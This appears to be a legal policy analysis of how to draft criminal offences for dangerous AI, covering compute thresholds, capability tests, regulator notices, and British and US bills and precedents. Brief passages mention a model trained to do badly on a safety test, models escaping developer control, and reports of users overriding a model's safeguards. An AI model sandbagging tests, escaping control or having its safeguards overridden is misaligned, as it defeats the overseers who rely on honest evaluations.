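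The other definition originally covered systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" might have included a very effective propaganda tool. The version introduced refers to the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most people fear but no easier to test than clause 3 of the British bill.

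The American bill also bans systems that show even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Any competent chatbot can deceive people if asked to, for example by writing a convincing excuse for missing work.

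Another characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their description, the bill would make it a crime to develop, possess, fund or deploy systems that companies already use. Reason is a libertarian magazine generally hostile to regulation, but this objection depends only on the wording. A press release does not bind a court, but defence lawyers would have trouble arguing that the sponsors meant something narrower.

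The maximum sentence is 20 years, and the penalties also apply to reckless violations. The September summary proposed a "corporate death penalty" and compared the prison sentence to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that a nuclear weapons programme is much easier to recognise than a system that "could lead to" something nobody has built.

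The two bills have much the same weakness, but only an American court could strike down an offence because of it. *Johnson* would give the defence a strong argument against the ban on precursors, because the judge would have to predict how an existing system might develop into an imagined one. The judge might prefer to uphold the ban by limiting it to the six listed characteristics, but those are not much clearer.

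Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The existing bill uses that term once and does not define it, so he would need new wording. The British material autonomy test could be a starting point if the drafters defined "stage" and required the human approval to be genuine.

### Counting operations

Besides its permanent bans, the American bill would pause work on advanced AI systems until a new federal department had set rules for them. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained using 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. This threshold is clear, and several laws already use similar ones.

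| Law or bill | Number | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious incidents |
| SB 53, for large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | The developer must also publish a safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same two numbers | Similar duties from 1 January 2027 |
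| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce the risk |
| Sanders and Casar bill | 10^25 operations or more | Development stops until the new department is ready |

In California, New York and the European Union, the computing threshold only determines who has extra duties, and the EU lets a provider argue that its model should not trigger them.

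A developer can estimate the number before training begins. The usual formula is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just above the Californian threshold. The developer knows this months before the model exists, and a lawyer can check the arithmetic without an expert's opinion.

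Many modern models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 50 billion per token and is trained on the same data, the calculation becomes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24. This is a twentieth of the previous figure and below even the European threshold. The model will probably be less capable than one that uses all its parameters for every token, but the difference will be much smaller than a factor of 20 suggests.

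The formula also leaves out training that comes after the model has learned to predict text, such as practice on programming problems with rewards for correct answers. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^24 operations for this, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. SB 53 expressly counts later training by the developer, and the preamble to the EU AI Act also mentions generating artificial training data. A criminal offence would have to be just as explicit, or two honest engineers could get different totals for the same model.

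Even a complete count of the computing power used in training would leave out what people use to run the model. Many models give better answers if they can work on a problem for hours, or make hundreds of attempts and choose the best. A customer with enough money may therefore get a dangerous result from a model that was below the threshold when its developer finished training it.

Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the cost. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs only 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 500 times fewer than the trillion-parameter model it might learn from. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the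 computing cost more than $5 million. This second threshold closes only part of the gap, because a developer who spends less would still not be covered.

### Counting revenue, deaths and damage

A revenue limit is even easier to check, because accountants already calculate the figure. SB 53 uses one to spare small companies the expense of writing a safety framework. But revenue would be a poor test of who is guilty of building something dangerous. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would fall below the limit, while a large retailer that trained an enormous but harmless shopping assistant might exceed it.

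SB 53 also uses numbers to define "catastrophic risk", the danger that a safety framework must address. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

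The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear after a disaster, when officials can count the dead and insurers can add up the damage. Before a disaster, a developer has to predict how many people a model might hurt, and no measurement will settle whether the answer is 40 or 60. The words "foreseeable" and "material" then matter more than the numbers. A statute could safely use the thresholds to define an offence of causing a catastrophe, but they would add much less certainty to an offence of risking one.

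The requirement of a single incident also excludes a chatbot that gives fatal medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations, much as *Rimmington* excludes separate acts against individuals from public nuisance. Californian legislators may have wanted to confine the law to sudden disasters.

### Perplexity as a measure of ability

In late 2026 two leading AI companies disagreed about whether one number could measure a model's ability directly. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

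Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is about eight. Perplexity has an advantage over a count of training operations because it is measured on the finished model. A developer who found a way to train an equally good predictor with fewer operations would still face the same limit.

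Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Such training can make a model far better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

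Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but Kaplan's objections are sound. Training a model to be a helpful assistant can make it worse at predicting ordinary prose, so a developer could get below a limit without making the model less useful. A statute would have to specify which version of the model to measure, on which text, and how to divide that text into tokens. The text would also have to stay secret so that nobody trained a model on it, and developers then could not check for themselves whether they were breaking the law.

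Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement between companies, where a flawed measure does less harm because the parties can agree to change it. The same flaws would be more serious in a criminal offence, because someone facing prison has a strong reason to find a way round the limit.

### Combining a number with a test

A limit on computing power is clear, but it becomes a less accurate measure of danger as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. A definition based on capability tracks the danger more closely, but it leaves experts to decide who is guilty, often after the model has been built. A drafter can reduce these problems, though not eliminate them, by using a computing threshold to determine who must test their models and making the offence depend on a published test.

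A clause of this kind might apply to any model trained on more than 10^25 operations. The developer would have to run a test published by the AI Security Institute, in which the model tries to break into 100 computers without help. If the developer knew that the model had broken into more than 20, it would be a crime to continue training it without first getting the Institute's permission. Failing to run the test could be a separate offence with a lower penalty.

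The London company would then have known that it could lawfully continue training at 12 break-ins but had to stop and ask before it reached 31. The student with the bird photographs would not have risked prosecution. The prosecution would have to prove what the company knew, and the test results would normally be enough.

The clause would not cover the model that used 50 billion parameters per token, at least until later training pushed it past the threshold. A dishonest developer might also train its model to do badly on the test, so the Institute would need to run some tests itself. The figure of 20 is arbitrary, since a model that breaks into 19 computers is hardly less dangerous than one that breaks into 21, but speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and drivers can still obey them.

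## Making it a crime to mislead or disobey a regulator

A statute can create a criminal offence without defining a dangerous model. In a two-step design, a regulator first gives a named company a specific instruction, such as to hand over its test results by Friday or to switch off a feature. The company commits a crime only if it disobeys or misleads the regulator. The regulator still has to judge whether the model is dangerous, but it does so when it writes the instruction, so the company learns the answer before it has to act.

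British workplace safety law has worked this way since the 1970s. If a health and safety inspector thinks that a bakery's dough mixer creates a risk of serious injury, he can serve a prohibition notice ordering the bakery to stop using it. A baker who has read the notice knows that the mixer must stay off, even if another inspector would have judged the risk differently. Using it anyway is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

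### Misleading ministers about self-driving vehicles

The most detailed British law of this kind for AI is the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which follows recommendations from a three-year Law Commission review, according to Gardner's *Automated Vehicles Act*. Under the Act, ministers authorise self-driving vehicles, and each vehicle has a company responsible for its safety. The vehicle must be able to travel to an "acceptably safe standard". A crime defined by that phrase would be very uncertain, but ministers, rather than a jury, apply it when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle. They must have regard to safety principles that both Houses of Parliament have approved.

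The main offences concern information. Under section 24, a company commits a crime if it gives ministers false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its vehicles, or fails to provide safety information that the rules or a notice require. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely a vehicle is likely to travel. Anyone who destroys or alters such information to keep it from ministers also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years.

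Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew its information was false, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised all due diligence.

Section 20 deals with information notices, which must specify what ministers want to know, in what form and by when. A company that ignores such a notice, or gives a materially misleading answer, commits an offence even if the information has nothing to do with safety. The maximum sentence is two years.

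Section 25 contains the aggravated offence. Suppose a company's tests show that its car sometimes fails to see pedestrians in dark clothing, and the company leaves those tests out of the results it sends to ministers. Later, while driving itself at night, the car kills a man in a dark coat. Prosecutors would have to prove that the missing tests would have made a reasonable person see a greater risk of this kind of accident. They would not have to prove that ministers would have kept the car off the road, which avoids much of the difficulty over causation in manslaughter. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The company would have a defence if it proved that its concealment no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for example because it had since sent ministers the tests and they had let the car stay on the road.

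In their 2022 joint report, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission recommended these offences mainly because a regulator judging a self-driving system has to rely on the developer's account of how it works and what went wrong in testing. The Commissions also wanted companies to report mistakes and learn from them, which is hard if every report can lead to a prosecution. The Act reflects this concern by generally barring prosecutors from using a person's answers to a notice to convict that person of another crime, such as manslaughter, though they can use the answers to prove that the person lied.

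The Act also specifies which individuals are liable. Ministers can require a company to nominate somebody to take responsibility for the information it provides. If the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the nominated person commits it too, unless she proves she took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Other senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. A company therefore gains little by keeping bad test results from its managers, whereas it might benefit from doing so under the general law.

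The Act is more lenient towards companies that disobey a safety instruction. If a company breaks the rules, or one of its vehicles commits a traffic infraction, ministers can send the company a compliance notice telling it what to do. Ignoring the notice leads to a financial penalty, not a conviction. Ministers can do without a criminal penalty because they can also suspend the vehicle's authorisation. Nobody needs an authorisation to release a chatbot in Britain, so an AI regulator would have nothing to suspend and might need a criminal penalty to make companies obey.

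The official text still marked all these provisions as not in force at the end of May 2026. The government says it plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so the courts are unlikely to interpret the offences soon.

### Orders to remove, suspend or shut down

The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to disobey some of Ofcom's decisions about protecting children, and in 2026 Parliament added an offence of breaching an Ofcom decision on removing intimate images shared without consent. Both the company and its executives can be liable. A platform commits these offences only if it fails to do what Ofcom has already told it to do, so an executive can hardly say that she did not know what the law required.

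The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would create three offences of misleading or disobeying a regulator, each with a maximum sentence of two years, alongside its offences that carry life sentences. Clause 19 of ControlAI's May draft would make it a crime to give false information to conceal something relevant to the Act. But the clause covers only information provided under clauses 12 and 13, which deal mainly with suppliers of computing power and with precautions in training. A developer who lied to an inspector about a model's scores on hacking tests would be answering under clause 25, so clause 19 would not apply, and prosecutors would have to argue that a false answer is a failure to comply with the inspector's request.

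The other two offences punish disobedience. They apply to anyone who, without a reasonable excuse, disobeys either of two kinds of order:

| | Suspension notice (clause 26) | Emergency direction (clause 29) |
|---|---|---|
| What the minister must reasonably believe | The person has broken the Act or is likely to, and the activity creates a "material risk" of contributing to superintelligence | A precursor skill is reaching a level that threatens national security, and the direction is necessary |
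| Must the person have done anything wrong? | The minister must think so, or expect it | No |
| Maximum length | None stated | Six months, renewable |
| Other limits | The notice must state its grounds | The minister must state the evidence, consider milder measures and explain any renewal to Parliament |

The emergency direction is much better designed, although it covers the more urgent case. A minister who wanted to avoid its limits could often use a suspension notice instead, because almost any advanced training might be "likely" to break a law this broad. Clause 28 also makes it a crime for anyone who receives a notice to fail to provide whatever assistance is "reasonably required", which brings an open standard back into the criminal trial.

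Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. They would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026.

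The amendment would require data centres to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment and holding regular exercises, and would make it a crime not to. Oddly, it does not clearly make it a crime to refuse the shutdown order itself. An operator that met every preparation requirement but kept its machines running after an order might therefore commit no offence. The offence of failing to prepare also has no stated penalty and no defence of reasonable excuse.

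### When the regulator writes the crime

Critics can object that this design lets a regulator create crimes, which *Knuller* held only Parliament may do. Parliament still formally creates the offence of disobeying a valid order, but in practice the regulator decides, without a debate or a vote, which conduct by a particular company can lead to prison.

The objection is strong if the Act lets the regulator order whatever it thinks appropriate, but much weaker if the Act limits the grounds, content and duration of an order. The law on prohibition notices, for example, lets an inspector act only against activities that risk serious injury. A regulator applying such limits is more like a judge granting an injunction than like a legislature.

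The order must also be specific, which the one in *Hashman and Harrup* was not. Compliance notices under the Automated Vehicles Act can also be vague, though less so, because they may describe a result and leave the company to work out how to achieve it. For example, a notice to "take the actions necessary to stop your cars running red lights" would be acceptable. Such vagueness does less harm when the penalty is only financial.

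### Precise orders with unclear grounds

An order can be clear and still be arbitrary. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using it. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the department cited reports that people could override the model's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the order in effect required Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone.

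The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the department most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law that allows it to privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models. About two weeks later, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access (Bove, 2026).

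This two-step offence carried a very severe penalty, as a wilful breach of US export controls can lead to 20 years in prison. Anthropic knew exactly what it had to do, but neither it nor its competitors could learn from the law which weaknesses would lead to an order or how to avoid the next one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order a "standardless export letter". The order gave fair warning but did little to limit officials, and limiting them is the other main reason for requiring certainty.

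Secrecy is sometimes justified, because publishing a weakness may help people exploit it. But the regulator could give the company its full reasons in private and publish the legal basis and a short summary.

### Asking a court to give the order

Anthropic did not object to such a power. It said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", according to S&P Global. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The leaked text does not name its author, but Anthropic said it represented the company's proposals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

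Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, defined by the same figures as in SB 53, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency could suspend a model. A single court in Washington would hear these cases, and its first order could last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

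The draft leaves its penalties blank or in brackets, and a framework Anthropic published in June proposed civil penalties, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. But American judges can imprison people for defying a court order, so disobedience could be a crime even if the bill did not mention a crime.

A judge with no stake in the result would hear the company's case before it had to obey, but this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects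 that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider it anyway, since that harm would be the department's whole case, but adding a sentence to the bill to require this would remove the doubt.

After the criticism Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, on which state laws it would override.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model without a court order after making a written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. That would be quicker, which matters if a model is already attacking a power grid, but the company would have to obey before a judge had seen the evidence. A drafter could combine the two approaches by letting the regulator suspend a model for a few days and requiring a court's approval for anything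 longer.

### Why appeals matter

A business can appeal to a tribunal against a prohibition notice. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Ltd* (2018), inspectors had stopped an oil company from using corroded stairways to a platform's helicopter deck. Tests the company later commissioned showed that the metal was strong enough. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal could consider the results, even though the inspectors did not have them when they served the notice. An AI company with a similar right of appeal could use new tests to show that its model lacked the ability that had worried the regulator.

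The May draft of the superintelligence bill contains no right of appeal. A company could ask the High Court for judicial review, but the judge would normally consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the minister was right about the model. Sobel's shutdown amendment does better in one respect, because when ministers act against a suspected offence, the High Court could cancel some of the measures or order compensation. The amendment does not give the court these powers over the original shutdown order.

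A company that waits for its trial to challenge an order may be too late. In *R v Wicks* (1997), a landowner prosecuted for ignoring a planning notice wanted to argue that the council had acted in bad faith. The House of Lords held that he should have challenged the notice earlier by other means. At the trial it was enough that the notice was valid on its face and that no court had set it aside. A year later, in *Boddington v British Transport Police*, which concerned smoking on a train, the Lords held that a defendant can usually challenge a general rule at his trial, since he may have had no earlier opportunity. A company named in an order would probably be in the landowner's position. The two-step design removes the argument about danger from the criminal trial, so a drafter has to give the company another way to make it.

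### From warning sign to breach

Suppose Parliament applied the vehicle offences to AI health assistants and gave a regulator the power to order a company to switch off a feature. The assistant described earlier recommends an adult dose in one of every 2,000 conversations about children's medicines. This time the company has already released it, and on 2 March a pharmacist reports one of the errors to the regulator.

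The next day the regulator sends an information notice demanding every test of children's doses since January, by noon on 10 March. The company has two reports. The first, on an older version of the assistant, records one error in 50,000 conversations. The second, on the current version, records one in 2,000. The company sends only the first. A tester tells the regulator about the second, and on 13 March the regulator orders the company to switch off all answers about medicines for children under 12 from 6 p.m. the next day. The company instead instructs the assistant to refuse questions about "children", so it still answers a mother who writes about "my six-year-old".

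The company committed its first offence at noon on 10 March. It might say that the second report was only a draft, but the notice asked for every test. The second offence began at 6 p.m. on 14 March. The company might claim a reasonable excuse for this one, because nobody can make a chatbot refuse a subject every time, but it could have taken the whole assistant offline. An order should require something the company can certainly do, and the regulator could have avoided this argument by ordering the shutdown in the first place.

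If a child died from an adult dose on 20 March, prosecutors could charge the aggravated offence, because the missing report would have shown a greater risk of that accident. The most serious limitation of the design is that it would not cover a death on 1 March, when the company had not yet disobeyed or misled anyone. If the assistant has 6,000 conversations a day about children's medicines, it recommends an adult dose about three times a day, or 36 times between the pharmacist's report and the deadline for switching off the answers.

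Manslaughter and health and safety law would still apply to the earlier death, with the difficulties already described. A drafter can also shorten the delay by requiring companies to report dangerous test results without being asked. Concealing the second report would then be a crime from the day it was due, even if no pharmacist had noticed anything.

### How the design scores

| Question | Misleading the regulator | Disobeying an order |
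|---|---|---|
| What is the conduct? | Clear for false statements; less clear for selective ones | As clear as the order |
| Who can commit it? | Companies that give or owe the regulator information, and the people they nominate | Only those who have received an order, and sometimes their executives |
| What must they know or intend? | Under section 24, nothing, but they can prove that they took care | They know of the order, and usually have a defence of reasonable excuse |
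| What does it add? | It covers concealment before anybody is hurt | It covers dangers that no existing offence clearly describes |
| Could prosecutors charge everyone covered? | Mostly, though large submissions will contain honest mistakes | Yes, if companies can first appeal against a bad order |
| Does the sentence fit the mildest case? | Five years is high for a careless omission | Two years suits most cases |

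These scores are better than those of the other AI safety offences, largely because the design applies to few people and the regulator tells them what to do. The student who posts a copy of an ordinary model would not commit a crime unless a regulator had written to him first. For the same reason, the design works badly once a dangerous model's weights are public. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing them, but nobody can obey an order to retrieve the copies, and the regulator cannot send notices to thousands of people whose names it does not know.

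## Keeping a definition up to date

A regulator can write a new order whenever the technology changes, but a definition in an Act stays the same until somebody amends it. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act applies to search engines and to services where users share content with each other (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, Ofcom has confirmed that the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and does not generate pornography. These definitions are fairly clear, but they left out a product that millions of people were already using.

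A drafter who expects this to happen again has four options:

- Parliament can amend the Act each time. MPs and peers can then debate and rewrite every word, but they usually have to wait for a suitable Bill.
- The Act can let ministers change the definition by regulations. This can be quicker, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.
- The Act can use open wording from the start, so that courts can apply it to products nobody foresaw.
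- The Act can require somebody to review the definition at fixed intervals. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its main definitions every year from 2027. The bill in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years.

A review changes nothing by itself, so it has to accompany one of the other options.

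### When a detailed rule is worth writing

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between detailed and open wording mainly as a question of cost. A detailed rule is given its content before people act, whereas a court gives an open standard its content afterwards, when applying it. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to do research before writing a good one. Standards usually cost more to use because each person needs advice about what the words mean and each court has to work out their meaning again.

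Detailed rules are therefore worth writing when the same kind of conduct happens often, and standards are better when cases are rare or very different from one another. In a simplified form, a rule is cheaper overall if:

number of decisions × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a ministry spends an extra £3 million on testing and consultation to write a detailed rule about releasing AI models, and the rule saves a developer £20,000 in legal advice on each release. The savings match the extra spending after 150 releases. If developers make only 40 releases before new technology makes the rule useless, the ministry should have written a standard.

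The value of updating a definition depends on how often people need to know the law, not how often prosecutors use it. An offence that leads to one trial in ten years may still affect thousands of decisions about what to release.

On this argument, an offence aimed at tools for making abuse images should be detailed, because many people adapt and share image models in much the same way. A standard suits the largest training runs better, because only a few companies can afford them and each run may use methods that nobody has tried before. This is a problem for criminal law, because the proposed offences with the longest sentences concern exactly those companies. Wrongful convictions and lawful projects abandoned out of fear are also harms, and a life sentence makes them serious enough to justify a detailed rule that would otherwise not be worth the effort.

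A regulator often does not know how much a precaution would cost a company. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that a regulator that starts with a standard can watch what companies do, infer their costs and then set a more suitable requirement. But companies that are large relative to their market can behave strategically to influence that requirement. If four leading AI laboratories expected a court to judge "reasonable steps" by industry practice, each would have a reason to do less. A rule made in advance avoids this problem, although the laboratories would still lobby over its wording.

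### Computer hacking: an undefined word that lasted

In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold broke into Prestel, a British Telecom service that sent pages of information over telephone lines. Schifreen had found an engineer's account whose user number was a row of 2s and whose password was 1234. They also got into the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mailbox.

No statute made hacking a crime, so prosecutors charged Schifreen and Gold with forgery. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 a forger makes a false "instrument", which can be a disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored". The prosecution argued that typing an engineer's password created a false instrument inside the Prestel computer, in the part that held the password while checking it. A jury convicted them in 1986, and the judge fined Schifreen £750 and Gold £600.

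The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1987, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988). The computer had held the password only for a moment before deleting it, which did not count as recording or storing it. The Court of Appeal had said that obtaining access by a trick was not a crime, and that Parliament could make it one if it wished.

Parliament did so with the Computer Misuse Act, which came into force on 29 August 1990, 28 months after the Lords' decision. The Law Commission had recommended new offences in 1989, and a backbench MP, Michael Colvin, then introduced the Bill. The Act's basic offence is using a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

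The Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not define "computer". The Law Commission had thought a definition unnecessary and perhaps foolish. In 1997, in a case about the clock on a breath-testing machine, Lord Hoffmann described a computer as a device for storing, processing and retrieving information. That description covers phones and rented servers as well as it covers the computers of 1990, and the lack of a statutory definition has caused very little trouble.

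Lawyers have instead argued about the meaning of "unauthorised". In 1997 the High Court held that two police officers who obtained information from the police computer for private reasons had not broken the Act, because they were entitled to use the computer for police work. Two years later the House of Lords rejected part of that reasoning.

The Act also needed amending. In 2004 a teenager, David Lennon, sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. A district judge ruled that he had no case to answer, because an email server exists to receive emails and its owner consents to receiving them. The High Court disagreed in 2006, and Parliament rewrote the relevant section the same year to cover attacks that stop a computer from working properly. The new wording came into force in October 2008.

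A drafter can therefore leave a word undefined if it does not separate the guilty from the innocent. In the hacking offence, guilt depends mostly on the lack of permission, so the exact limits of "computer" hardly matter. "AI system" could also be left undefined in an offence of making a tool for child abuse images. But a ban on superintelligence must define "superintelligence", because nothing else in the offence makes the conduct criminal.

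### New drugs: lists and then a broad ban

Drug laws show what happens when manufacturers design products to fall outside a definition. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans substances by name or by chemical family, and ministers can add to the list with Parliament's approval. In April 2010 they added mephedrone, a stimulant that shops were selling openly. Some sellers switched to naphyrone, which ministers added in July. By 2014 European monitors were recording about two new substances a week.

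The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which came into force on 26 May that year, works in the opposite way. It covers any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, then exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and the drugs already on the 1971 list. A person can be imprisoned for up to seven years for making or supplying any other such substance if they know, or are reckless about whether, somebody will take it for its effects. Possessing a small amount for personal use is not a crime under the Act, except in prison.

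The government's drug advisers warned in 2015 that only human experience can conclusively prove that a substance is psychoactive. Prosecutors have had to rely instead on expert evidence, including laboratory tests of how a substance acts on brain receptors.

The advisers also considered poppers, which people inhale for a brief rush. They thought poppers fell outside the definition because the drug affects the brain only indirectly, by widening blood vessels, and ministers agreed. In *R v Rochester* (2018), a case about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect was enough. People selling poppers had followed the government's reading of the Act and now had reason to doubt it.

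In August 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide collapsed because hospitals use the gas as an anaesthetic and the Act exempts medicines. Two months later, in *R v Chapman*, the Court of Appeal held that canisters sold for recreational use were not medicines. Even so, the broad Act did not remove the need for the 1971 list. In November 2023 ministers added nitrous oxide to it, which made it a crime to possess the gas for its effects.

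The Home Office's evaluation, published in November 2018, found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the substances. Convictions in England and Wales rose from 28 in 2016 to 152 in 2017. In surveys, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used the substances in the previous year fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. However, some of the trade moved to street dealers, and use remained a serious problem among prisoners and homeless people. The evaluation could not attribute all the changes to the Act, partly because ministers had added a large family of synthetic cannabis drugs to the 1971 list in December 2016.

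The Act was certain enough for its main purpose, since shopkeepers selling "legal highs" knew that it applied to them. Its open wording was also tolerable because, once coffee and beer were exempted, it covered few respectable products. An AI offence drafted in the same way, banning any model "capable of" assisting a serious crime, would initially cover nearly every general-purpose model, and the exemptions would have to include most of the industry.

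### Deepfakes: how long the gap lasted

People were pasting famous faces onto naked bodies long before modern AI. The easy, convincing version dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted AI-made pornographic videos of actresses and the press noticed in December. These are the dates on which English law caught up, for images of adults:

| Conduct | Offence in force | Time since December 2017 |
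|---|---|---|
| Sharing a fake intimate image | 31 January 2024 | Just over 6 years |
| Creating one, or asking somebody else to | 6 February 2026 | Just over 8 years |
| Supplying a tool for making them | 29 June 2026 | 8½ years |

Parliament created the offence of sharing non-consensual intimate images in the Online Safety Act and the offence of creating them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (JMW, *Non-consensual intimate images*). According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), the government's original proposals put responsibility on individuals and would not have made the AI models illegal.

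The length of these gaps had little to do with finding the right words. Parliament had used the term "pseudo-photographs" for fake images of child abuse since 1994. When it made sharing private sexual images a crime in 2015, it expressly excluded images that were sexual only because somebody had altered them. In 2022 the Law Commission recommended an offence of sharing altered images but not one of merely making them. Parliament created the offence of making them in June 2025, and ministers took almost eight months to bring it into force.

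For most of this time the government had not decided that the conduct should be a crime. A power to add offences by regulations would not have helped much, since ministers would have had the same doubts. Once the government decided, it acted quickly. It tabled the tools offence, section 66I, in February 2026, after what JMW describe as a public outcry over sexualised images made with Grok, and the offence was in force 18 weeks later.

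### The power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act

Grok also exposed the gap in the Online Safety Act, because Ofcom could investigate the social network X over the images but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ministers asked Parliament for a power to close the gap by regulations, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave them one by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act.

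The power lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from "illegal AI-generated content" and the risk of people using AI services to commit or assist the serious crimes that the Act lists as priority offences. It applies to any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if only part of the service does so, which would include a bank's AI help desk and a recipe website with a writing assistant.

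The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that the regulations can exempt some services, set thresholds for others, impose duties similar to the Act's existing ones and give Ofcom matching powers to enforce them. It gives two main reasons for leaving this to regulations: the government had not yet gathered the evidence it needed to write detailed duties, and the power would let it "move quickly" afterwards instead of waiting for another Bill.

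Baroness Kidron's complaint that the power was "limitless in wording but uncertain in application" is partly right. According to Parallel Parliament, officials could not assure her that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She also objected to giving "one person in one department" the power to change what Parliament had spent years debating. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* also highlights ministers' power to amend any provision of the Act, and Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reports fears of weaker democratic scrutiny.

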